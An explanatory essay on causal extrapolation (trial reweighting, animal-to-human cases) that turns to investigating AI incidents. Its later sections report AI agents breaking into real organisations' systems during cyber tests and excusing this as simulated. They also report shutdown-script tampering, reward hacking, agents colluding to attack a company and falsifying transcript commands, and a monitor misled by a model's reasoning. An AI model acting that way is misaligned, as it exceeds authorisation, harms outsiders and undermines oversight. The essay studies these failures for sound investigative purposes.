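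Extrapolation means applying a causal finding from the population studied (the source) to a different one (the target). The target may be older patients, people in another country or, when the source is a laboratory animal, humans. An effect doesn't always carry over, so researchers have to decide whether the two populations are similar enough. Supporters of mechanistic evidence think it is most useful for making this decision.

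### Reweighting the results of a trial

In the simplest case, the two populations contain the same kinds of people in different proportions. Suppose a trial finds that a drug raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points in young patients and by 2 points in old ones. Then:

expected effect in the target = the sum, over all groups, of (the group's share of the target × the effect in that group)

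| Population | Young | Old | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | 70% | 30% | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 points |
| Target | 20% | 80% | 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 points |

A health service that simply used the trial's average would expect about twice the benefit that its own patients are likely to get.

Webster-Clark, Breskin and colleagues (2025), in *Transporting*, set out the conditions for this kind of calculation:

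- The trial gives the right answer for the people who took part.
- People in the same group respond in the same way in both populations.
- The treatment is the same in both, and taking part in a trial does not itself change the outcome.
- Every kind of person in the target also appears in the trial. If the trial had no patients over 80, there is no effect to reweight for them.

Mechanisms matter most for the second condition. Researchers need to reweight only for factors that change the size of the effect and are more common in one population than in the other, but they may not be able to identify those factors from the trial's data. Suppose the invented drug works only after a healthy liver has converted it into its active form. Patients with healthy livers then gain 12 points, and the rest gain nothing. In the trial, five in six young patients had healthy livers but only one in six old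 patients did, so the average benefits were 10 and 2 points. If half of the old people in the target population have healthy livers, their average benefit will be 6 points, and the average for the whole target will be 6.8 points instead of 3.6. A researcher who knew how the drug worked would have reweighted for liver function and predicted 6.8.

Webster-Clark and colleagues applied the method to a trial that compared two chemotherapies for breast cancer and enrolled patients between 2002 and 2010. Their target population was 46,739 American women diagnosed between 2018 and 2022. Only 25.6% of the women in the trial were 60 or over, compared with 60.1% of the target population, and tumours without hormone receptors were about three times as common in the trial. The trial found that the risk of dying within six years was 1.3 percentage points higher with paclitaxel than with the other treatment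 (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 3.2). After reweighting, the difference was 2.4 points (−0.3 to 5.5). Both intervals include zero, so the calculation gives little reason to think that the effect differs between the populations.

It also shows that knowing which factors matter is not enough if nobody recorded them. The protein HER2 affects how a breast cancer behaves and which drugs work against it, but HER2 status was unknown for 53% of the women in the trial, so the researchers had to group them with women who had tested negative.

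Reweighting also assumes that the same mechanism operates in both places. *Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) gives the example of extra lessons, which might help pupils get more out of school in one place but get them stigmatised by classmates in another. Adjusting for the number of pupils who get extra lessons would then push the estimate in the wrong direction.

### Comparative process tracing and the extrapolator's circle

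In a 2008 book, the philosopher Daniel Steel proposed comparative process tracing, a way to check whether the mechanisms in two populations are similar enough for a causal finding in one to apply to the other. Researchers first work out the mechanism in the source population. They then compare it with the mechanism in the target population at the stages where the two are most likely to differ.

His main example is aflatoxin B1, a poison made by mould. It was much more likely to cause cancer in rats than in mice. People who had eaten it had high rates of liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes the same cancer. Researchers therefore needed to know whether humans responded to the poison more like rats or more like mice.

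1. In all three species, the body turns aflatoxin into a reactive product. Mice do this even faster than rats.
2. Mice then neutralise the product very effectively, but rats and humans do not.
3. In rats, the remaining product binds to DNA and causes a characteristic mutation, which also appears in human cells in the laboratory.

Steel concludes that the rat is the better guide to humans.

Applying a causal finding to a different population faces a problem that Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. To know that the source and target populations are similar in every way that matters, researchers would apparently have to know how the cause works in the target population. But then they would already know that it causes the effect there and would not need the original study.

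Steel argues that researchers need to know only part of the mechanism in the target population. They can skip stages that are unlikely to differ between the populations. They can often also skip the stages before a bottleneck, a stage that the whole effect must pass through. For example, if aflatoxin damages human DNA in the way it damages rat DNA, any differences in how the two species process the toxin have not prevented the damage. *Assessing the role of evidence of mechanisms in causal extrapolation* (Pérez-González and Iranzo, 2021) argues that this shortcut requires that no other route bypass the bottleneck and that any important difference at an earlier stage show up at the bottleneck.

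Howick and colleagues argue that Steel's comparison doesn't escape the circle, because it relies on studies of humans, and once those are available the rats are redundant. They also object that one of these studies used only blood samples in the laboratory and measured no clinical outcomes. But the second objection weakens the first. Blood samples can show how the human body handles aflatoxin, but not whether people who eat it get cancer. The rat studies link damaged DNA to tumours. Each kind of evidence fills a gap in the other, so neither is redundant. Williamson argues more generally that researchers can establish that the mechanisms are similar without having clinical studies of the target population good enough to establish the causal claim there.

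The circle is harder to avoid when nobody in the target has yet received the treatment. People had been eating aflatoxin for years, so researchers could look for its effects. Khosrowi contrasts this with a government considering handing out mosquito nets for the first time. The nets prevent malaria only if people hang them up properly, and in some places people have used them for fishing. Existing statistics from the target cannot show how people there would use the nets, because nobody has one yet. The government could test the insecticide on local mosquitoes and ask people what they would do with a net, as Khosrowi suggests, although people do not always predict their own behaviour well. It could also hand out nets in one district and see what happens. That would make the original study partly redundant, but this is more a philosophical problem than a practical one.

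### Tumours in rats and saccharin

In the 1970s, researchers found that rats fed very large amounts of saccharin developed bladder tumours. The FDA proposed a ban in 1977, but Congress required warning labels instead. Later research traced the tumours to the rats' urine, which is concentrated and rich in protein. High doses of sodium saccharin cause crystals containing calcium phosphate to form in this urine. The crystals injure the bladder lining, its cells multiply to repair the damage, and some eventually form tumours.

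Human urine contains much less protein, and these crystals do not form in people who eat saccharin. IARC downgraded saccharin in 1999 because of this difference. Other evidence supported the decision. Saccharin does not damage DNA directly, monkeys that ate it for up to 24 years had no bladder tumours, and studies of people found no consistent link. The labels disappeared after 2000.

Williamson describes three other chemicals for which IARC had to decide whether tumours in rodents were relevant to people. The table also includes compactin, the first statin, which Parkkinen and Williamson (2017) discuss in *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology*.

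| Substance | Result in animals | What researchers learned later | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| d-Limonene, from citrus peel | Cancer in male rats | The kidney damage depends on a protein found only in male rats | IARC did not extrapolate to humans |
| DEHP, a plastic softener | Liver tumours in rats and mice | By 2000, that one mechanism seemed irrelevant to humans; by 2011, that there were others, some of them relevant | IARC lowered its rating in 2000 and raised it again in 2011 |
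| Acrylonitrile, used to make plastics | Cancer in rats | Smoking probably explained the earlier correlations in people | IARC lowered its rating in 1999 |
| Compactin | No effect on cholesterol in rats | Rat livers make more of the enzyme that the drug blocks, which cancels its effect | It worked in dogs and monkeys, and statins are now widely used |

DEHP illustrates the risk of reading too much into a single difference between species. Showing that one mechanism does not operate in people removes a reason to think a chemical is dangerous to them, but it doesn't show that the chemical is safe. For saccharin, studies of monkeys and humans helped to provide evidence of safety.

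### The TGN1412 trial

TGN1412 was an antibody that activated T cells, a type of white blood cell, by binding to a receptor called CD28. It could do this without the other signals T cells normally need. Its developers hoped to use it against autoimmune diseases and cancer. They tested it on cynomolgus and rhesus monkeys, because the part of the receptor outside the cell has the same sequence in these monkeys as in humans. The monkeys tolerated it well.

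In March 2006, researchers in London gave six healthy volunteers a drug at one five-hundredth of the dose that had not harmed monkeys. All six had a cytokine storm, in which immune cells release signals that activate more immune cells, which then release more signals. Their organs began to fail, but all six survived. Parkkinen and Williamson mistakenly report a death.

The likely explanation is that the human cells that drove the reaction carry CD28, but the equivalent cells in monkeys do not. The developers had compared the receptor and were right that it matched, but they missed this difference in which cells carry it. In Steel's terms, the drug had a route to harm that bypassed the stage they compared.

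The case also shows why safety is harder to extrapolate than harm. To conclude that a chemical harms people in the way it harms rats, researchers need evidence that one harmful mechanism operates in people and that nothing cancels it out. To conclude that a drug is as harmless in people as in monkeys, they need to know that people have no other mechanism through which it could do damage, and understanding one receptor well can't establish that. *Causal Disanalogy I*, a sceptical account of animal research, makes the broader claim that we do not know before human tests whether people differ from the test animals in an important way.

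That is too pessimistic about cases such as saccharin, but it is a good reason to be careful with the first human dose. The London researchers dosed the volunteers about ten minutes apart, which left little time to see how the first one reacted. Waiting a day between the first and second volunteers would have protected most of them, even without a better understanding of the mechanism.

### Are mechanisms known well enough to help?

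Howick and colleagues regard the circle as only one of four problems. The others are:

- **Researchers often miss mechanisms.** The heart drugs that increased mortality did so through one that nobody had suspected.
- **Mechanisms found in the laboratory may not work the same way elsewhere.** In the laboratory, St John's wort increases the activity of enzymes that help to break down about half of known drugs, including many steroids. A clinical study nevertheless suggested that it did not reduce levels of certain steroid hormones.
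- **The same drug can have opposite effects.** For example, drugs for epilepsy can both prevent seizures and cause them.

Williamson replies to each of these objections. First, researchers can sometimes establish that two mechanisms are similar without knowing all the details, for instance by finding the same result in many species. Second, clinical trials with strict entry rules also take place in artificial conditions. Third, only knowledge of mechanisms can explain why a drug has opposite effects in different people. The first reply is the strongest. The second shows only that trials share the problem, and the third is little help to a doctor who needs to predict a drug's effect.

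Pérez-González and Iranzo offer a useful compromise. They think mechanistic evidence is much more reliable for blocking an extrapolation than for supporting one, because one important difference between the populations is enough to block it, whereas supporting it requires knowing about nearly all the stages where they might differ. This pattern fits most of the cases in which Howick and colleagues accept that mechanisms help. The liver breaks down benoxaprofen, and frail elderly people have weaker livers, so doctors should have suspected that the drug would be more dangerous to them. Aspirin helps patients whose stroke came from a blocked artery but may harm those whose stroke came from a burst one, so doctors scan patients to find out which kind they have had.

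Differences in how people live can matter as much as differences in their bodies. A nutrition programme in Tamil Nadu, India, provided food for young children and taught their mothers about nutrition, and severe malnutrition fell by at least a third among children aged 6 to 24 months. A similar project in Bangladesh had little or no effect. Families often gave the extra food to other members or used it to replace ordinary meals. The project also concentrated on mothers, but men did the shopping in rural Bangladesh, and in many households the mother-in-law made the decisions about food.

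Howick and colleagues point out that this explanation came after the project had failed, and that a plan to bypass husbands and mothers-in-law might have made them abusive. They are right that knowing about a difference is not the same as knowing how to fix it. But a few interviews beforehand could have revealed who bought the food, which would have been enough reason to question the plan. When nobody can be confident about the target population, they sensibly suggest introducing the treatment slowly, recording what happens and changing it if necessary.

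### Extrapolation and the Russo-Williamson thesis

Extrapolation also provides an apparent counterexample to the Russo-Williamson thesis. IARC classed benzo[a]pyrene as a human carcinogen without studies of people exposed to it alone, so the agency seems to have established a causal claim without showing a correlation in humans.

Wilde and Parkkinen (2019), in *Extrapolation and the Russo–Williamson thesis*, consider two ways to defend the thesis. They reject the first, that the mechanistic evidence was good enough to establish the correlation by itself, because masking is too hard to rule out in something as complex as the body. They argue instead that IARC extrapolated the correlation from animals to humans, using evidence that the mechanisms were similar. For example, chimney sweeps and coke-oven workers had one of the same DNA adducts as the animals, and lung tumours in non-smokers exposed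 to coal smoke had mutations like those in the tumours of mice that had received the chemical.

Wilde and Parkkinen appeal to robustness to show that this extrapolation was reliable. A result is robust if it stays the same across very different experiments. Benzo[a]pyrene caused tumours in mice, rats, guinea pigs, hamsters, rabbits, monkeys, newts and ducks, and a peculiarity of one species is unlikely to explain the tumours in all eight.

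The strength of this argument depends on how different the species are. Suppose the result in each species has a 1 in 5 chance of being due to a peculiarity of that species. If these chances were independent, the probability that all eight results were due to peculiarities would be about 1 in 390,000. But four of the eight species are rodents, which may share a peculiarity. If they count as one group, the probability is about 1 in 3,000. Newts and ducks strengthen the argument more than another rodent would. By the same reasoning, the agreement between two closely related monkey species was weak evidence that TGN1412 would be safe.

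Robustness also can't rule out that humans are the exception. Early in the 20th century, Nikolai Anitschkow showed that feeding cholesterol to rabbits damaged their arteries, but later experimenters did not find the same susceptibility in rats and dogs. Some species evidently had a protective mechanism, and humans might have had one too. Williamson thinks people were right not to consider the claim about humans established at that stage. For benzo[a]pyrene, the evidence from exposed workers makes it much less likely that humans have such protection.

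Wilde and Parkkinen's defence is consistent, but it makes the thesis less demanding. Defenders already allow excellent trials to establish that a mechanism exists without separate laboratory evidence. On their account, similar mechanisms and animal experiments can also establish a correlation in humans without any statistics on the humans concerned. A critic could say instead that IARC first inferred that the chemical causes cancer in people, and that the correlation follows from this.

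However, the mechanistic evidence mattered more here than it does after a series of excellent trials. Under its rules, IARC would have classified benzo[a]pyrene as only a possible carcinogen based on the animal tumours alone.

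## Finding the cause of an AI incident by re-running the model

People investigating a failure of an AI system can return the model to the moment before it went wrong, change one detail and let it continue, and they can do this hundreds of times. This is behavioral replication, which means reproducing a failure, or changing the inputs to see whether it goes away, without examining the model's internal computation. By contrast, IARC's experts could not dose people with benzo[a]pyrene to see whether they got cancer, and doctors rarely risk restarting a drug that may have caused a serious reaction. Behavioral replication has its own problem of extrapolation, though, because the re-runs take place in an artificial setting and the original failure may not have.

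### How a language model acts

A language model is a program that takes in text and calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers connect a model to tools so that it can act, and they call such a model an agent. When the agent writes a command, such as one to open a web page, another program runs it and adds the result to the text, and the agent continues from there. Before most actions, the agent also writes out its reasoning. The instructions, reasoning, commands and results make up a transcript, which investigators can read afterwards.

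Investigators can't read the cause of an action off the program's code, which only sets out the arithmetic. The model's behavior depends on billions of numbers that training has adjusted little by little, and no programmer chose any of them with a particular action in mind. Each piece of text is also picked partly at random, so the same model can continue the same transcript differently each time. Investigators therefore have to work with rates, as in a clinical trial, even when they want to explain a single event.

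"Why did the model do that?" can mean three things, and each needs a different comparison.

| Causal question | Comparison that helps to answer it |
|---|---|
| What in the situation triggered the act? | The same model with one detail of the situation changed |
| What disposition, or general tendency, produced the act? | The same model in many situations, and other models in the same situation |
| What in training produced the disposition? | Models whose training differed in one respect |

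For example, a missing instruction may have triggered an act that a more cautious model would not have committed even without the instruction. The missing instruction then explains why the act happened on that occasion, but not why this model was prone to it.

### Why Anthropic withdrew its first explanation

On 30 July 2026 the AI developer Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In these tests, a model has to break into a fictional company's machines and find a hidden piece of information. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In September Anthropic published a longer assessment, which added a fourth incident.

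| Model | What it did | How it described its target |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, in four runs | Entered the systems of a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional one, and copied user data | Real, but part of the exercise |
| An internal research model | Lost its target when the test machine shut down, entered another organisation's system, and stopped after recognising a real company | Part of a replica of the internet |
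| Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, and used one firm's credentials to enter its database | Simulated |
| An early version of Opus 4.6 | Made its target unreachable by accident, tried eight times to give up, and entered an outside system | Part of the exercise |

The July account, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), explained the acts mainly by what the models believed. In their written reasoning, the models described the systems they reached as simulated or as part of the exercise. Anthropic therefore blamed the test set-up more than the models, judging the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A post on the forum LessWrong, *claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals*, objected that this explanation needed more careful thinking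 about belief, because a model may reason its way to whatever conclusion lets it carry on.

By September, Anthropic agreed that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they had written. Its researchers had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the incident by itself, and the copies judged 79% of the results likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described only about 1% that way.

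Some difference is unsurprising because the copies saw each result without the instructions that ruled out internet access. But evidence that the internet was real should add up. Suppose those instructions made a simulation 1,000 times as likely as the real internet, and each sign of reality was twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Ten independent signs would bring the odds to about even, and Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions.

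The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. Shortly after it settled on its plan, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that it might. By the time it published the software, almost none did. It also acknowledged possible harm more often when the question came as a private note that its operators would not read (27% compared with 13%).

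The July account described it as somewhat reassuring that the internal research model stopped without anyone telling it to. When the researchers re-ran the model from that point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have about a 49% chance of stopping within 120 actions and 94% within 500. If the chances are not independent, it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is right. Either way, a single run in which a model stops is weak evidence of how reliably it would stop again.

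### Editing the transcript

Anthropic's main way of testing for triggers was to resample edited transcripts. It works like this:

1. The researchers choose a point in the transcript, usually shortly before a harmful act.
2. They copy everything up to that point and change one thing, for instance by adding a sign that the target is real. They leave another copy unchanged.
3. They let the model continue many times from each copy. None of its commands reach a real system. In longer re-runs, another model makes up the results.
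4. A further model, the grader, classifies each continuation according to whether the harmful act occurred.
5. The researchers compare the rates.

The copies are identical except for the edit, so no confounder from earlier in the transcript can explain a difference in their outcomes. In this respect the comparison is better than a randomised trial, where the groups match only on average.

For Opus 4.7, the researchers counted how often the model engaged with the real company's system in any way, including just reading its pages.

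| Change to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Changed things, scanned or tried to get past security | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| An explicit prohibition in the instructions | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These percentages are consistent with as few as 48 runs per row, and with 48 runs, 69% and 67% differ by a single run. The company record may have made no difference because Opus 4.7 already accepted that the company was real. When asked directly, it said the company was real 89% of the time, but it also claimed to be authorised 75% of the time. The notice and the prohibition addressed the claim of authorisation, and both sharply reduced the model's engagement. This is good evidence that the lack of clear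 limits on the task was a trigger, the easiest kind of cause to remove.

In 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind obtained a similar result in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* Palisade Research, a group that tests AI models for dangerous tendencies, had reported that some models tampered with a script meant to shut them down partway through a set of maths problems. This looked like self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda read the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same test and concluded that it was trying to finish the problems. When they added an instruction that allowing the shutdown took priority, the tampering stopped in Gemini and in two OpenAI models.

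Unclear priorities therefore seem to have triggered the tampering. The result is weaker evidence against self-preservation, because a model with a mild tendency to resist shutdown might still obey a clear order. Palisade later reported that some models interfered with the script even when explicitly instructed not to.

Mythos 5 responded differently from Opus 4.7.

| Change to Mythos 5's transcript | Result |
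|---|---|
| Signs that the internet was real, just before it committed to its plan | It wrote that the target might be real in 88% of runs instead of 11%, but acted outside the test about as often as before (roughly 45%) |
| A line stating outright that the system was on the public internet | It never published the software by the original route, but in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so |
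| A reminder of the limits of the task, immediately before its next action | It stopped in 90% of runs |
| The same reminder three turns earlier | It stopped in 40% of runs |

In the original transcript, the model claimed that everything was simulated while acting harmfully, and the July account attributed the harmful acts to this belief. But when the model was made much more likely to write that its target might be real, it did not act more carefully. The claims and the acts may instead have a common cause, as Fisher suggested for smoking and lung cancer. A strong tendency to finish the task could produce both the harmful act and the reasoning that excuses it.

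Whether the situation was real did matter to Mythos 5, since the outright statement changed its course, but it seems to have continued as long as there was any room for doubt. Anthropic calls this recklessness, and calls the one-sided reading of evidence biased reasoning. The reminder's position also had an effect, which suggests that a few turns of the model's own activity can outweigh an instruction.

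For the internal research model, written beliefs mattered more. It always backed off when the researchers began its next piece of reasoning with a statement that the target was real, and never did when they began with a statement that everything was simulated. But a neutral opening also raised the rate from 5.5% to 14%, so some of the effect may come from inserting any text at all. Having no permitted way to stop seems to have been another trigger. When allowed to end a broken task without penalty, the model always did so within four turns of losing its target.

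The three models did similar things in similar tests, apparently for partly different reasons. An investigator who concluded only that the models thought the test was a simulation would have missed this difference, and might have expected Mythos 5 to behave well if the test were more realistic.

### Simulating the whole test

A resampled transcript already contains the model's earlier misdeeds, and the momentum effect suggests that these make further misdeeds more likely. So to learn about a model's disposition, researchers also need to run it from the beginning of the task. Anthropic did this with a simulated hacking exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 committed at least one severely harmful act, such as breaking into an outsider's system or deceiving a person, in 82% of 150 runs. The newer models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%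 of runs.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had its own incident when it ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of the ten were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%), and the other was among the 79 runs with all other models (about 1%). The runs used the real internet rather than a simulation, so they are valuable support for the view that Mythos 5 was unusually prone to such acts.

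Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) followed up the incident for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and recorded how often each model tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider. Four of these models were also in Anthropic's simulation.

| Model | Severely harmful act (Anthropic) | Tried to deliver harmful code (Järviniemi and colleagues) |
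|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Both tests put Mythos 5 far ahead of the rest, but their percentages for the other models differ by a factor of five to a hundred. Anthropic counted a wider range of acts, including faking an identity, and its simulator tried to draw out bad conduct. The ranking is therefore more informative than the percentages, which don't show how often a model would do harm in ordinary use.

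Even the ranking of the models depends on the kind of task. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 did worse than its other released models across all the replications, but in the simulations of ordinary coding work, Mythos 5 tried to get out of its restricted environment in 59% of runs and the older Sonnet 4.6 in 70%.

A low rate can also be misleading. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver harmful code in the institute's scenarios, but in its reasoning it mostly cited practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5 mostly cited harm or the limits of the task. With fewer obstacles, GPT-5.5's rate might be considerably higher. The obstacles could be masking its tendency to try, much as other factors can mask a drug's effect.

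Järviniemi and colleagues also replayed the real incident. Long transcripts don't fit into a model's working text, so the model periodically replaces them with a summary. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to that summary that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. Once there were about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually acknowledged, when asked directly, that continuing would harm someone. It continued in every run, even with all 16. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

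In Anthropic's re-runs, by contrast, a single plain statement had been enough to block the original route. The difference may be due to where the text was placed. Anthropic added its statement to the latest result, whereas the institute's clarifications were part of a summary of earlier work, and the model then had up to 50 turns to drift away from them.

### Looking for a cause in training

Establishing that a model has a disposition doesn't show where the disposition came from. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few early exercises designed to teach restraint, and one version without them. Some of the exercises made a task impossible and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. The version trained without the exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it.

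After the incidents, researchers took a copy of the model from midway through training and trained it further on a larger set of such exercises. A grader then scored biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios, from 1 (best) to 10 (worst).

| Version | Mean score for biased reasoning |
|---|---|
| Midway through training | 5.2 |
| Continued with more alignment exercises | 2.8 |
| Mythos 5 as released | 4.1 |

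Both training runs started from the same weights, so comparing them is close to an experiment on training itself. But each condition had only one model, and two training runs can differ by chance. The released version's training also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. If the other version's did not, this difference could be a confounder, because a model that has learned not to ask may be less likely to check before acting.

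Anthropic considers removing the early exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the problem. As a cause, the removal is an absence, like a missed vaccination. It may explain why nothing corrected the tendency, but not what produced it.

The researchers also searched the training records for that. Mythos 5 had justified reckless or dishonest acts by calling its surroundings simulated in about 0.025% of its training episodes, mostly in computer tasks with a broken or missing solution. In those episodes it was right about the simulation. But the rate fell during training, which would be unexpected if training had been rewarding such reasoning. Anthropic found no definitive root cause.

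It suspects reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training without doing the task as intended. In one simulation, a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to reward hack attacked an outside company in 38% of runs, while none of the eight released models did. The experiment shows that such training can produce this kind of conduct, but it can't establish whether it did so in the single case of Mythos 5.

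### Simulations, graders and blinding

All the severe acts in Anthropic's exercise occurred in runs where the model had described the whole environment, or just the people in it, as fake. In a simulation that description is correct, so some of these runs may be weak evidence of what the model would do to real people. Yet models also describe real systems as simulated, as Mythos 5 did, so Järviniemi and colleagues are right not to discard such results. The runs on the real internet are especially useful because this doubt does not apply to them.

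Newer models may also do better because they recognise that they are being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in a test in only 2% of the institute's scenarios, while the newer Claude models did so far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use. They left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the replays because it so often identified its environment as simulated. In the 100 scenarios, it stated in 89% of runs that its command results were fabricated.

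Both teams used models to grade the runs because there were too many for people to read. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates, which is sensible if the grader makes errors at the same rate in each condition. If it missed a fifth of Opus 4.7's engagements with the real system in both conditions, the true rates would be higher than 69% and 23%, but the first would still be three times the second.

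The grader's errors may differ across edits, however. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which also uses a model to read transcripts, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident. When the researchers removed Mythos 5's written reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. The reasoning had evidently led the monitor to treat harm as impossible. If reasoning affects a grader in the same way, any edit that changes what the model writes could also change how the grader scores the model's actions. This is detection bias, which clinical trials address by blinding the assessors. Likewise, graders judging actions should not be shown the reasoning or told which edit the researchers made.

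Outside investigators can repeat this work. METR, which evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate all four of Anthropic's incidents, initially for eight weeks. It can see transcripts from outside the period in question and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. Anthropic's researchers also examined the models' internal activity, but considered the results only weakly suggestive.

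### An incident with hundreds of agents

Some incidents are much harder to re-run. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks, and the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and about 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Three investigators from METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

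They give a plausible account of the trigger. Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and these were usually the ones that began looking for ways to cheat. The agents wanted to know how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, and apparently attacked Hugging Face for clues. Redwood Research's edition of the same report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), adds that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because it would help the group's research and they tended to help their peers.

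This explanation of why the agents joined comes largely from their own written reasoning, the kind of evidence that misled Anthropic in July. It is more credible here because an agent that admits wrongdoing is less likely to be making an excuse. But the transcripts are not a perfect record even of the agents' actions. Some agents had worked out how to make a different command appear in place of the one they ran, and the investigators found small falsifications of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

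The link between impossible tasks and cheating is also still only a correlation. OpenAI could test it by running one large group of agents on solvable tasks and another on a mixture like the original, both cut off from the internet. The agents would have to run together, because more than 90% of those active on the message board during the attack joined in, and replaying a single transcript can't show how they influenced one another.

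## Deciding whether an AI incident finding needs interpretability evidence

Re-running a model can show that a missing instruction led to a harmful act, but it can't show what the network computed before acting. Anthropic found that a model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to that computation. This section covers when investigators also need to examine the model's internals.

A language model processes text through a series of layers. For every piece of text, each layer computes a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. The last layer's activations determine how likely each possible next piece of text is. Anyone with a copy of the model can record or overwrite any of these numbers, but working out what they mean is much harder.

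### Reading and changing activations

| Method | What researchers do | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Train a simple classifier to predict something from the activations, such as whether the model will refuse a request | The activations contain the information, though the model may not use it |
| Sparse autoencoder | Train a second network to break activations down into thousands of separate "features" | The activations can be described in this way, though other descriptions may fit as well |
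| Translation into text | Train a system to describe activations in words | The activations may have the content described |
| Activation patching | Copy activations from one run into another | The copied activations affect the output in the cases tested |
| Steering | Add a fixed pattern of numbers to the activations | Pushing the model in that direction changes its behavior in the cases tested |

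The first three methods are only observational, so their results may be confounded. For example, a probe may predict refusal well because something earlier in the network affects both the activations and the refusal. Patching and steering remove this problem because they are experiments.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, separate three kinds of claim that researchers often conflate. Suppose a model normally refuses dangerous requests, but someone once tricked it into complying. A probe can show that the activations predict refusal. Steering can show that changing them changes how often the model refuses across a set of requests. Neither shows the third kind of claim, which is about what would have made the model refuse on that one occasion. Joshi and colleagues think claims of this third kind are mostly impossible to verify at present. That seems too pessimistic if investigators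 have kept the model and the request, since they can change the activations and run the same request again, though they still have to show that they changed only what they intended.

Patching and steering are difference-making tests on internal parts. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) that researchers learn what a component does by changing it and observing the model's behavior, so the usual contrast between "mechanistic" and "behavioral" methods is misleading. Marchionni and Reijula reached much the same conclusion about mechanistic evidence in general.

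Experiments on a model's written reasoning can also provide mechanistic evidence. A model reads that reasoning before it acts, so the reasoning is a step between the situation and the act. When Anthropic's researchers wrote the first line of a model's reasoning for it and the model then stopped its attack, they were testing part of a mechanism without using its activations. Williams and colleagues argue that no single level of description is the correct one, and that the best choice depends on what researchers want to do. An investigator who wants to prevent a repeat may need only the transcript, while one who suspects that the model had doubts it never wrote down has to examine the model's internals.

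### What the tools added to Anthropic's assessment

Anthropic used two tools to check whether Mythos 5 really mistook the internet for a simulation. One, a natural language autoencoder, describes activations in a paragraph of text. The other, the template lens, measures how closely activations resemble those that usually come before a given word.

Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of these (19%), the translated activations indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the nearby text did. The sentences that called the environment simulated contained no hedging words such as "probably" and "perhaps", but the template lens found signs of such words at 11.6% of positions in them, compared with 8.2% in a matched control.

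Both results suggest that the model had doubts it did not write down, but Anthropic calls them only weakly suggestive. The autoencoder can confabulate, that is, produce a fluent description of something that isn't there. The template lens scores single words, and those scores are hard to interpret.

Another reason for caution is that Anthropic gives a control for the second figure but not for the first. Suppose, with invented rates, that the autoencoder wrongly reported "real" in 15% of actions in a true simulation. It would then make about 35 such mistakes in 234 actions, and 44 would be unremarkable. If the rate were 2%, it would make about five, and 44 would be strong evidence. The activations may also have contained the information without the model drawing any conclusion from it. In one example, Mythos 5 wrote that it was at a simulated payment page, while the translation of its activations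 described a real one that had loaded. The page was real, so the activations may only have recorded what was on it.

The researchers also translated the model's activations while it answered questions about its conduct. In 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) that called its actions harmless, they found stable signs that it was rationalising. Anthropic says these signs may have an innocent explanation too, because the model was writing an argument that it was in a simulation, and a translation such as "building a justification for continuing" may only describe that argument.

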